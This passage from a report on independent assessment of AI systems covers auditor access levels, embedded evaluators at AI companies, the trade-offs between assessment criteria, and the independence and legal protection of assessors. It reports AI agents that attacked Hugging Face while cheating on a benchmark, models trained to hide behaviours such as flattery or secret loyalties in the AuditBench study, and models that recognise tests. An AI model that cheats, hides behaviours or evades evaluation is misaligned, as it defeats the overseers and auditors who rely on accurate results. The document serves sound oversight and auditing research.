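These burdens are a legitimate concern, and the Frontier Model Forum rightly ties the minimum level of access to the type of assessment. But it mostly leaves the choice of assessment to the developer, so a company could choose a narrow one and provide only the access it requires.

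Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal ways to give assessors deeper access without leaks. In the technical approach, the model stays on the developer's servers. The assessor sends an analysis program, and the developer's system runs it on the weights and returns the results. They call this de facto white-box access, because the assessor can run any white-box test but can't copy the model. In a variation, the assessor develops the test on a complete mock model, then submits it to be run on the real one.

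Deciding which results are safe to return is difficult. A few weights alone would reveal little, but some combinations of weights and activations could let an assessor reconstruct parts of the model. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process for settling disputes over individual requests. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested software that protects both sides' secrets during an evaluation, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

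One physical safeguard against leaks is to have assessors work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors, who come from about 80 countries, inspect nuclear facilities on site. Legal safeguards include confidentiality agreements and penalties for assessors who break them. Casper and colleagues add that AI companies regularly try to recruit one another's researchers, so employees may be more likely than assessors to pass on what they know.

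These remedies address leaks but save the developer little time. On-site work probably takes more time, since someone has to prepare the room, explain the internal tools and answer questions. Secure access also has to protect the assessor. Brundage and colleagues want test environments in which the developer can't watch or influence the tests, because otherwise it could train the next model to pass them.

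### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues link access to the confidence that an audit can justify. Each of their four AI Assurance Levels includes the access of the levels below it:

| Level | Typical length | Main access | What the audit can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, output probabilities, control over safety filters, some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems |
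| 2, moderate | At least months | Some model internals, samples of training logs, records of decisions, interviews with staff | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | Weights of all models, training data, internal safety communications, authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion |

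Query access alone falls below level 1, the lowest level, at which an auditor can also see output probabilities and switch off the filters. This extra access deals with part of Casper's objection about separating components. The paper recommends level 1 for all developers of leading models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

The higher levels exist because an auditor can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the company. A company may have a public chatbot with good safeguards and an internal version with wider permissions and fewer controls. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to treat the first as representative of the second. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the agents responsible for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face were internal to OpenAI and were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity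 benchmark. An assessor with unlimited queries to OpenAI's public products could have missed the risk.

Brundage and his co-authors estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. They describe these figures as loose and very uncertain. Several of them work for organisations that carry out assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so estimates from developers would also be useful.

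If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors can. This has much the same effect as Cen and Alur's presumption of non-compliance. It would give developers a reason to cooperate even when the auditor asks for a lot, provided somebody cares about the auditor's opinion.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge. Ten days later, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI published the areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, one of which would give a company time to fix problems before publication.

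Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to the original promise. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (15 October), six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may challenge these publicly without revealing the redacted content.

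Anthropic is planning three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

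On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors:

- Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, as it explains in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
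- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will also publish what it finds.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, depending on the evaluation. The list includes unfinished versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the engineers responsible. This goes far beyond query access, and the Frontier Model Forum, in its report, wants developers to protect some of this material.

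Critics object mainly to the limits on staff access and scope. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet.

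Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR proposed. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI concedes the point about METR in its own announcement. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's pledge. That conclusion seems fair, because someone who can speak only to approved colleagues doesn't have an employee's access, whatever files they can open.

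The restriction on conversations matters because assessors can't ask for a document or an internal model they don't know exists, and an employee who mentions it in passing can fill that gap. Assurance level 2 includes interviews across several departments. The OpenAI assessors may see source code and training data, which is deeper access than level 2 usually requires, but each of them looks at a small part of the company, so a good result would apply only to the part they examined.

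An assessor can also have plenty of access but too little time to use it. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. Such an assessor should report the number of days and the share of the material that a person read, as well as the list of what the company made available.

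## How the four criteria conflict

The algorithms in *Data-Efficient Paradigms for Personalized Assessment of Taskable AI Systems* nearly meet all four criteria when used to assess a café robot with a good simulator. With most other systems, doing better on one criterion means doing worse on another. Some of these trade-offs come from the limits of current tools, but others would remain however good the methods became.

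### Interpretability and correctness

A description that people can use has to be short and in familiar terms, so it groups some different situations together. Suppose a warehouse manager divides boxes into "light" (under 15 kg) and "heavy", and a robot can lift 20 kg close to its body but only 12 kg at arm's length. If the robot works at arm's length throughout the tests, and a tenth of the light boxes weigh more than 12 kg, the description will give it a 90 per cent chance of lifting a light box. That figure depends on the mix of boxes in the tests, so if another manager's light boxes all weigh 13 kg, the robot will not be able to lift any of them at arm's length.

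The assessor could add "at arm's length" and a finer scale of weights, but then the manager has more to learn. The assessor could also keep the manager's terms and report only that the robot can lift some light boxes and not others, which is true but not very helpful. Piorkowski, Hind and Richards point out in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (2022) that any measurement loses information. A credit score, for example, may help predict whether someone will repay a loan, but it leaves out many facts about them.

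This conflict is unavoidable because, whatever limit a reader sets on how much they will learn, some systems are too complicated to describe fully within it. Better methods can still help the assessor find the few extra concepts that matter most, such as the café robot's charge.

### Interpretability and generalisability

Descriptions such as "the robot is holding the item" for a café robot and "the answer contradicts its source" for a chatbot don't carry over from one system to the other. An assessor can look for broader terms. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a way to rate how demanding each test question is and to derive a profile of a model's abilities that applies across tasks and domains. Such a profile makes it easier to compare two chatbots, but a law firm would have to rate its own contracts on the same scales before it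 could predict how either would handle them.

Another option is ordinary prose. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025), one language model designs tasks for another, then summarises what the second model can do. A prose summary needs no fixed vocabulary, so this approach could work for almost any chatbot. However, the first model is instructed to focus on surprising successes and failures, and a buyer may care more about routine work.

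Piorkowski and his co-authors describe a similar tension between standard assessments, which allow comparison, and assessments customised to one use. A measure of fairness between people, for example, is irrelevant to a model that predicts manufacturing defects. They consider it an open question how summary scores can stay comparable when they are based on different measures.

Broad terms will always describe a particular job in less detail than specific ones. However, the effort needed to write specific terms depends on current methods and could fall. A language model has already produced the categories for describing a penetration-testing agent, so assessors may soon be able to use one general algorithm and, with little effort, create a new vocabulary for each kind of system.

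### Interpretability and minimal demands

Assessors may need the developer's help to write the evaluation functions. Suppose a hotel wants to know when its cleaning robot will block a corridor. The simulator only gives coordinates. To tell from these whether the corridor is blocked, the assessor needs the corridor's width, the robot's outline with its arm extended, and the space a wheelchair needs to pass. The hotel can measure its corridors, but the developer has to supply the outline and explain the coordinates.

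Both the developer and the hotel benefit if the assessor writes the rule from a page of documentation, because the developer has less work and can't choose a lenient definition of "blocked".

Most of this conflict comes from current methods. In the 2021 image experiments, the assessor's classifiers recognised each predicate. A classifier that could recognise a blocked corridor on video would make the coordinates unnecessary. The assessor would still need the developer's help with concepts that have no visible sign, such as an overheating motor.

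### Correctness and generalisability

Verma and colleagues' theorems assume that only the system changes its environment. One of their test systems controls the lifts in a building. In a real building, passengers press buttons and hold doors open, so the assumption fails.

An assessor could test the lifts at night, when the building is empty, and get a description with a guarantee, but it would cover only lifts without passengers. The assessor could instead watch the lifts during the day and count failures. Under its usual assumptions, the 3/n rule would then give an upper limit on the failure rate with passengers, but it would not show which conditions cause a failure.

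Correctness and generalisability necessarily conflict, because a theorem that covers more systems can assume less about each of them and so can't prove more about any one. Researchers can find assumptions that more systems satisfy, as Verma's group did when it extended its methods to actions with chance outcomes. But no method can give the same guarantee for every possible system.

### Correctness and minimal demands

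COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. *Why it Remains Challenging to Assess Artificial Intelligence* (Brecker, Lins and Sunyaev, 2023), a review of 50 articles, cites it as a system whose owner treats the calculations as trade secrets and doesn't disclose them publicly for audit. Outsiders can compare its scores with what defendants later did, but they would need the formula to establish exactly how the program weighs each factor.

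*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* reports that Google, while lobbying the European Union in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. The paper calls this claim unsubstantiated.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much deeper access currently helps. The researchers trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and further training made it less likely to admit to it. An automated investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

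With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent without access to the model's internals. It had another model write varied texts, which the model under test continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or changed the model's activations helped with some versions, but none did as well overall. One of them, designed to make the model more honest, reduced the success rate to 22.3 per cent.

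This is weaker evidence against white-box access than it appears. The tools that read activations used 50 generic prompts, while the best query tools used varied prompts written by another model. Without that help, the query tools did no better than ordinary chat, so the variety of prompts may matter more than the type of access. The gains also largely disappeared on the versions that were hardest to audit. An assessor who didn't already know the answer would still have to work out which of the ten guesses, if any, was right.

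Access to records of real use may be more useful than access to internals. Vishal Srivastava, whose theorem about hidden switches shows the limits of querying a model, also calculates how many samples are enough for an assessor who can look inside it. If a detector reads the switch correctly 90 per cent of the time, whether it is on or off, his formula gives about 62,000 samples to estimate the failure rate to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. But this assessor is also allowed to draw samples from actual use, which his black-box assessor is not. By a standard bound that he uses in his proofs, anyone with about 740 random samples from actual use could reach the same accuracy by counting failures, provided they could recognise each one.

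Special access can distort a result. Brundage and colleagues note that when an assessor is testing how well a company detects misuse across many accounts, the company has to treat the assessor like any other customer.

Correctness and minimal demands on developers inherently conflict, because some facts about a system don't show in its outputs. An assessor who asks for less access therefore loses some accuracy, and the amount depends on the question and the tools. For many questions the loss is probably small today, because the tools for reading internals are still immature.

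### Generalisability and minimal demands

A method that doesn't use a system's internals works on more kinds of system and requires less from each developer, so generalisability and minimal demands on developers usually support each other. They conflict when assessors want a common interface, because every developer then has to build it.

Even minimal access to a model places demands on its developer. Piorkowski and colleagues take the minimum to be sending the model inputs and examining its outputs. They point out that this may require a company to open its model to calls from outside its firewall, control who makes them and protect any sensitive data. The company could run the assessor's tool itself, but its staff might need considerable training, and the assessment would no longer be external.

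The same requirement can also be easy for one developer to meet and hard for another. Suppose the interface must let an assessor start the system from any chosen situation. A chatbot company can do this by loading an earlier conversation, but a lawnmower company may have to extend its simulator to slopes, ponds and flower beds that its engineers never modelled.

Most of this conflict comes from the transition to a common interface. If robot software already came with one, as the AI Interface Specification would allow, each developer would have little left to build. Some conflict would remain, because an interface simple enough for every system may leave out information that an assessor needs about a particular system.

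### Five methods compared

Assessors can combine several methods, each with different weaknesses. In red teaming, for example, experts try to make a system fail, as an attacker or a careless user might. Brundage and colleagues report that the results depend on the experts' skill and that red teaming often lacks rigour in practice. The system could also do more harm than the worst failure the experts find would suggest.

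The ratings in the table are judgements, not measurements.

| Method | Interpretability | Correctness | Generalisability | Minimal demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-based capability descriptions | Good: conditions and outcomes are in the user's terms | Strong within its assumptions, which include a complete vocabulary | Limited: each kind of system needs a new vocabulary, and open-ended conversation has no complete one | Fairly good if the developer has a simulator, poor if it has to build one |
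| Fixed benchmarks | Mixed: a score is easy to read but hides when the system fails | Weak for real use: tests can be faulty, and models may have seen the answers | Good among systems that accept the same kind of input | Very good: an ordinary account is often enough |
| Expert red teaming | Good for each failure, since people can read what happened | One-sided: it can prove that a failure exists but not that none does | Good: experts can adapt to a new system, though different experts find different things | Good for public products, less so if experts need a version without safeguards |
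| Inspection of internals | Poor for most users: an expert has to translate the findings | Promising but uneven: tools that help with one model may fail on another | Limited: many tools depend on the model's design | Poor: the developer has to share weights or run the analysis securely |
| Audits of documents and processes | Good for regulators and buyers, less useful to someone giving the system a command | Strong on what the company did, indirect on what the system will do | Good: most companies have records and staff to examine | Poor: it takes staff time and exposes confidential material |

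No method does well on every criterion. Kim and colleagues require assessors to cover both process and outcomes, which in practice would take at least two methods.

### A medication-delivery robot

Suppose a hospital is considering a robot that carries medicines from the pharmacy to the wards. A nurse types a request, such as "bring the two o'clock insulin for bed 12", and a language model turns it into instructions. The robot collects a sealed container, drives to the ward and unlocks its drawer for a nurse with a valid badge.

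The hospital makes 400 deliveries a day and worries most about medicine going to the wrong bed. It decides to accept at most one such error in 10,000 deliveries, or about one every 25 days, because nurses also check the label before giving a patient anything.

The robot has only a few capabilities, so the assessor can use queries in the supplier's simulator to describe when it can collect, drive and unlock. The language model accepts any text, but its job is easier to check than most conversations because the pharmacy's records list the right destination for each request, and a program can compare the model's instructions with them. The assessor can test 30,000 different requests without moving the robot. If there were no errors, this would support the hospital's limit for the language model's part of the work.

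The requests should come from the hospital's own records, with patients' names removed. Suppose that nurses on one ward write "the usual for bed 12" in a tenth of their requests, but only one in 1,000 of the supplier's test requests has that form. The assessor would need about 3,000 of the supplier's requests for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, but only about 30 from the ward. The hospital already has these records, so the improvement requires nothing from the developer.

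The assessor also has to test complete deliveries. If the language model leaves out the name of the ward, the robot may drive flawlessly to bed 12 on the wrong ward. Trial runs with empty containers could reveal this. Nurses and security experts should also try to get the interface to open the drawer without a badge.

Finally, the hospital needs records of incidents and updates. Brundage and colleagues report that providers sometimes switch to weaker models without telling anyone when their servers are overloaded, and update models in the middle of an evaluation. The purchase contract should therefore fix the model's version or require a new test when it changes. Brundage and colleagues also want public buyers to set audit requirements when they buy, with especially strong ones for health care.

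### Thresholds and totals

The hospital could choose between assessments by scoring each one from 0 to 10 on every criterion and adding up the scores. A high score for minimal demands means the assessment requires little from the supplier.

| Assessment | Interpretability | Correctness | Generalisability | Minimal demands | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark of the language model | 7 | 2 | 9 | 10 | 28 |
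| Capability description, 30,000 requests, trial deliveries and incident records | 8 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| All of these, plus the model's weights and a full audit of the supplier | 6 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 19 |

The benchmark has the highest total, even though it doesn't test any deliveries. It gains points for being easy to run and widely applicable, neither of which protects patients. Piorkowski and colleagues warn that a summary score can hide critical information in this way.

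If the hospital instead requires at least 7 for correctness, it has to reject the benchmark, and the second assessment has the higher total of the remaining two. If it requires 9, only the most demanding assessment is left, and the supplier may refuse it. If the supplier refuses, the hospital should not buy the robot, or should use it only to carry bed linen. A threshold can show that no available assessment is good enough, whereas choosing the highest total always selects one.

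The minimal demands criterion also works better as a threshold, since its purpose is to secure the developer's cooperation. Once the developer has agreed to an assessment, the hospital gains little by asking for less. Generalisability hardly matters to a hospital with one robot, but a regulator that has to compare thirty products could reasonably set a minimum for it.

Piorkowski and colleagues note that an acceptable value often depends on how people will use the system. Brecker and colleagues say it is an open question when an assessor can consider a system safe enough. The hospital should therefore set its own limit before it sees any results, so that neither it nor the supplier can adjust the limit to fit them.

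### Who does the work and who pays

According to Brundage and colleagues, philanthropists and AI companies currently provide most of the money for organisations that assess leading models. Assessors who depend on the company they assess have a reason to be lenient, and the paper compares this with the "rubber stamping" in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Insurers, regulators, business customers or an industry-wide levy could pay instead. Insurers are promising because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But there is little evidence on how well any of these alternatives works, and the paper doesn't recommend one.

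Thirty hospitals could share one assessment of the delivery robot. If it cost $450,000, each would pay $15,000. They could share the description of the robot and the misuse tests, but each would still have to test the robot on its own nurses' requests. Without a levy, each hospital would also have a reason to wait for the others to pay.

The last column of the table gives the most plausible payer for each kind of work, which isn't always who pays now.

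| Criterion | What the assessor has to do | What the developer has to do | Who should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Choose the reader, write the vocabulary and its rules, and test the report on similar readers | Give access to the simulator's states and explain its data | The buyers who want the report, sharing the cost where they need the same one |
| Correctness | Run enough varied tests, including ones that should fail, and report how many there were | List the capabilities and relevant quantities, announce updates, and give deeper access where the question requires it | Insurers, a regulator's fund or groups of buyers, so that the assessor doesn't depend on the developer |
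| Generalisability | Try the method on new kinds of system and publish the vocabulary and test software | Connect each product to a common interface | A levy or public funds for the shared method, and each developer for its own connection |
| Minimal demands | Justify each request and take on work that the developer doesn't need to do | Supply what the stated purpose requires | Whoever pays the assessor, because work that the developer avoids often becomes the assessor's |

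## What the four criteria leave out

Suppose the maker of the café robot pays three firms to assess it. They all use the same query-based method, which has worked on many robots and demands little of the maker, and they all write clear reports. Two firms include a predicate for spilling hot drinks and find that the robot spills one in 20. The third firm has no such predicate, and spilling changes none of the facts in its vocabulary, so its description is accurate in its own terms. The maker publishes the third report and keeps the other two confidential.

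The published report meets all four criteria in *Data-Efficient Paradigms for Personalized Assessment of Taskable AI Systems*, but it is a bad basis for letting the robot near customers. A better query algorithm wouldn't have helped, because the problems came from the vocabulary and the maker's freedom to choose among reports. A fifth criterion might therefore have to apply to the assessor, or to the institutions that pay and protect assessors, as well as to the method.

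### Independence and the payer

Independence from the developer is a property of the assessor, but it depends on the institutions around them. Verma's dissertation assumes it by proposing third-party assessment. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of the US agency's report on AI accountability, argues for it. NTIA accepts that companies' internal evaluations are currently more mature than outside ones and benefit from better access, but considers them unlikely to be sufficient because companies may judge themselves leniently. It also does not see publishing internal assessments as an easy remedy, because staff who expect publication may examine their own product less rigorously.

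An assessor can be outside the company and still depend on it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes assessors who rely on regular contracts from one developer, own shares in it or later take a job there. Shares are a particular problem because some of the people with the right skills come from AI companies and usually can't sell their shares for some time. The paper cites Arthur Andersen as a warning. The firm audited the energy company Enron, earned millions from it in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud.

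They propose a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which comes to $9.5 million for a company that spends $19 billion and $50 million for one that spends $100 billion. If an audit at the lowest assurance level costs at most $600,000, as Brundage and colleagues estimate, even the smaller contribution would pay for 15 such audits.

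Who pays the assessor matters mainly because the payer decides who gets the next contract. An assessor who embarrasses a client may not be hired again, and both sides know this while the assessor is writing the report. If a fund awards the contracts instead, the developer can no longer threaten to withhold future work, or commission three reports and publish only one. Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate assessors between companies after a set period and give them a protected channel for reporting interference.

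One weakness of the plan is that it relies on the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to recruit the founding members and provide the initial funding. An independent non-profit would run the fund, but as long as contributions are voluntary, developers who dislike its choices can stop paying. A compulsory levy would be safer. The fund also can't force developers to give its assessors access.

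### Legal protection for assessors

Assessors who work without the developer's agreement don't depend on it for future contracts, but they may lose their accounts or face a lawsuit. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban researchers who reveal flaws. Only the law or the companies can protect researchers against this.

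Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes an online workshop on 28 October 2024 where many speakers called for such protection, known as a safe harbour. Deb Raji, a researcher who has audited AI systems, named retaliation as one of the barriers auditors face. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said existing law protects people who test software for security, but needs to explicitly cover tests for bias, discrimination and harmful outputs. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said it was unclear whom a researcher should tell about a flaw in a model's programming interface, since the flaw affects every company that builds on the model.

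On the day of the workshop, a US rule took effect without one of the protections AI researchers had asked for, an exemption from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act to study the "trustworthiness" of AI systems. Section 1201 forbids people to bypass the technical locks on copyrighted works, but the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years on the Copyright Office's advice. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the head of the Copyright Office, Shira Perlmutter, advised against this one because the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their online platforms, not from section 1201. She suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to help.

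Her reasoning was still useful to researchers, despite the refusal. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, which Geiger co-wrote, reports that in the Office's view three common techniques don't by themselves violate section 1201: using prompts that get around a model's safeguards, opening a new account after a ban, and evading limits on how fast a user can send requests. But breaking encryption for research unrelated to security probably remains illegal, and researchers may still be liable under other laws, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

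Some companies have since offered protection voluntarily. HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that reward people for reporting software flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. A company that adopts it promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith, to exempt them from some of its terms of service, and to support them if someone else brings a claim. The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls, so if a shop adopts it for a chatbot built on another company's model, the promise does not bind that other company.

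The Justice Department said in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. HackerOne has pressed it to explain how this applies to AI, but the department had issued no further guidance when the safe harbour was announced, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. CyberScoop also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of outside security research. OpenAI selects the members of its testing network, and Anthropic requires notice before a researcher discloses a flaw.

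The U.S. Copyright Office has opened another round of exemptions from section 1201, with the first comments on new requests due by 7 December 2026 (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). But an exemption wouldn't stop a company from closing a researcher's account, which was the threat Klyman and colleagues described. A banned researcher can open a new account without violating section 1201, but the company can close that one too.

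### Resistance to gaming

A developer can train a model on the test questions, and some models can recognise a test. How well an assessment resists both problems depends mainly on its method, and Verma's second criterion, correctness, already covers this. If a robot behaves better for the assessor than for its owner, a description based on the tests is wrong about how it behaves for its owner. However, the proofs behind that criterion assume that this doesn't happen.

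The developer also supplies the simulator, and could make the simulated gripper hold slightly more firmly than the real one. An assessor can check this without demanding anything of the developer, by anonymously buying a robot from a shop and repeating some of the runs on it.

Secrecy helps against gaming, but NTIA considers it critical that auditors disclose their scope and methods so that readers can understand and compare the results. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, as summarised by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), suggests a reasonable compromise: evaluators should be open about their purpose and methodology but withhold sensitive material, such as datasets on dangerous subjects and details of successful attacks.

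### Harms as well as capabilities

An assessor can describe everything a robot can do and still miss the harm it causes. Whether a report covers the harms that matter depends on the method, above all the choice of vocabulary and tests.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to advise third-party evaluators on behalf of nine countries and the European Union. This official guidance deals largely with tests of capability. It excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards, measurements of how a model tends to behave, and studies of whether a model helps people carry out a task, such as a dangerous one. The Network recommends using other kinds of evaluation as well, and new evaluators can't start with every kind at once. But an evaluator who used only the tests in the guidance would learn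 very little about how a model is likely to behave, even if they knew what it was capable of.

The guidance also warns that automated grading favours whatever a machine can easily score, which may differ from what the evaluator wants to know. It therefore advises evaluators to decide deliberately whether to automate, and to check automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

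The warning applies to Verma's method, in which every predicate needs a rule that a computer can evaluate. A rule for "the plate is on the table" is easy to write, but one for "the customer had to move out of the robot's way and was embarrassed" is much harder, so an assessor in a hurry will probably leave that predicate out.

The "target user" in the interpretability criterion may not be the person most at risk. The café owner is the user, but the robot is more likely to spill soup on a customer or get in a waiter's way. If the vocabulary contains only the owner's concepts, the report may omit harms to everyone else. NTIA wants auditors to ask whether developers sought the views of workers, consumers and communities. Before testing begins, an assessor could likewise ask waiters and customers what might go wrong, then check that the vocabulary can express each answer.

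### How the system was built and deployed

Queries can't show whether anyone needed a system in the first place. Kim and colleagues designed their framework for third-party assurance partly to answer questions of this kind. It has five design requirements:

- it examines both the process of building a system and the outcomes;
- it covers every stage of the system's life, from the first idea to monitoring, and everyone involved, including the people it affects;
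- it gives assessors clear instructions;
- it offers concrete recommendations for improvement;
- it has evidence that people can use it and that it works.

Their prototype has a table of who is responsible for what at each stage, a set of interview questions for each role, a grading table and a template for the final report. The grading table has four levels, from "lagging" to "industry-leading". A team is lagging on organisational feasibility, for example, if it never considered how people do the task today. The system then receives one of four overall grades, the lowest of which means the assessor didn't get enough access to judge.

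The researchers tried the prototype on two systems. For the first, a retired tool that had tagged business documents at a large private firm, they interviewed four employees. For the second, a tool for allocating housing assistance that a public agency was still testing, they interviewed seven people. They also gave six experts a ten-minute presentation and asked whether the framework seemed complete, usable and likely to work.

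The interviews uncovered problems that no query could have. One designer said the team behind the tagging tool was "building something that no one was asking for". Its intended users had hardly been involved at the start and disliked the tool when they saw it, and the firm never deployed it. Even a perfect description of the tool's capabilities could have left all of this out.

The two trials are a weak test of the framework. The researchers collected no training data, performance figures or documentation, so they didn't test the half of the first requirement that concerns outcomes. A strict assessor might have given both systems the lowest overall grade for lack of access. The interviews about the tagging tool also helped shape the grading table that the team then applied to the same tool. Nobody in need of housing took part, and one user of the housing tool doubted that such people would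 understand the questions. Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory, which is fair. Part of their funding came through a university centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services and could gain from a market for AI assessment.

One expert, a lawyer at a large car company, couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. This is only one opinion, but it supports Verma's prediction that developers will avoid demanding assessments. Another expert thought the framework was less applicable to general-purpose AI.

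### Findings that someone can act on

Methods differ in whether their findings are specific enough to act on. In Kim and colleagues' framework, an organisation with a low grade can look at the next column of the grading table to see what it has to do to reach the next level. A capability description can be similarly useful, since an owner who learns that the café robot often loses its charge can put a charger by the counter.

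Whether anyone acts on an assessment depends on the institution. Two of the experts wanted organisations to commit in advance to improving wherever they received low grades. According to Stanford HAI, Raji complained at the workshop that audited companies face little accountability. Even an excellent finding may achieve nothing if the developer can ignore it, and no change to the assessor's method can prevent that.

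### Affordable cost

Verma's fourth criterion limits the burden on developers, but an assessment can be just as impossible if it costs the assessor too much. That cost depends partly on the method. Verma's group has worked hard on this, and the dissertation's title describes its methods as "data-efficient", yet cost isn't among the four criteria. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science makes cost control one of three principles for designing a test, along with comparability and external validity (test conditions should resemble real use). The network leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation that use less computing power count as good practice.

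According to UK AISI's summary, France's national institute for AI evaluation advises assessors who can't afford every test to work out first which results are relevant to a decision. For example, if a café owner will never let the robot carry hot drinks, the assessor can skip the spill tests and spend the money on collision tests. Like minimal demands on developers, cost works better as a limit than as a score to add to those for the other criteria.

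### Verma's list beside the others

The other lists overlap with Verma's less than their wording suggests. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* reports eight principles for designing audits. Two of them, clarity and rigour, are close to interpretability and correctness, but the eight also include independence, continuous monitoring and access to information. Access to information is in tension with minimal demands on developers. NTIA includes interpretability among the questions for an audit, but applies it to the AI system, whose users should be able to question whether its outputs are justified, while Verma applies it to the assessor's report. NTIA's list also covers the quality of the data, the developer's internal controls and whether the developer contributes to a database of incidents.

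These lists are for audits, and Verma can reply that his isn't. He set the four criteria for an automated assessor that tells a user what a system can do, not for a body that certifies products or enforces a law. Such a body needs a pass mark, which a description of capabilities doesn't provide. The difference also has legal consequences. One commenter told NTIA that if auditors can be liable for false assurance, an audit should be as close as possible to a series of yes-or-no questions.

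The reply works well for an owner who runs the assessment program on their own robot. The owner pays for the assessment and has no reason to want a flattering result. They don't need a safe harbour to test the robot in their own café, and they can act on the description without knowing how the developer collected its data.

It works much less well for harms. The abstract of *Data-Efficient Paradigms for Personalized Assessment of Taskable AI Systems* says that the assessment should help the user understand "the limits of a black-box AI system's safe operability". A user can't learn those limits from a vocabulary that has no terms for the relevant dangers, so coverage of harms should be a criterion even for Verma's own purpose. Independence matters here too, because if the developer writes the rules behind the predicates, even a fully automated assessor will use the developer's definition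 of a spill.

The reply is also hard to reconcile with the name under which Skysong Innovations licenses the method, "Independent Audit and Assessment Framework". A hospital that licensed a product with that name could reasonably expect an audit that examines the supplier's data, controls and records, but the four criteria don't require such an examination.
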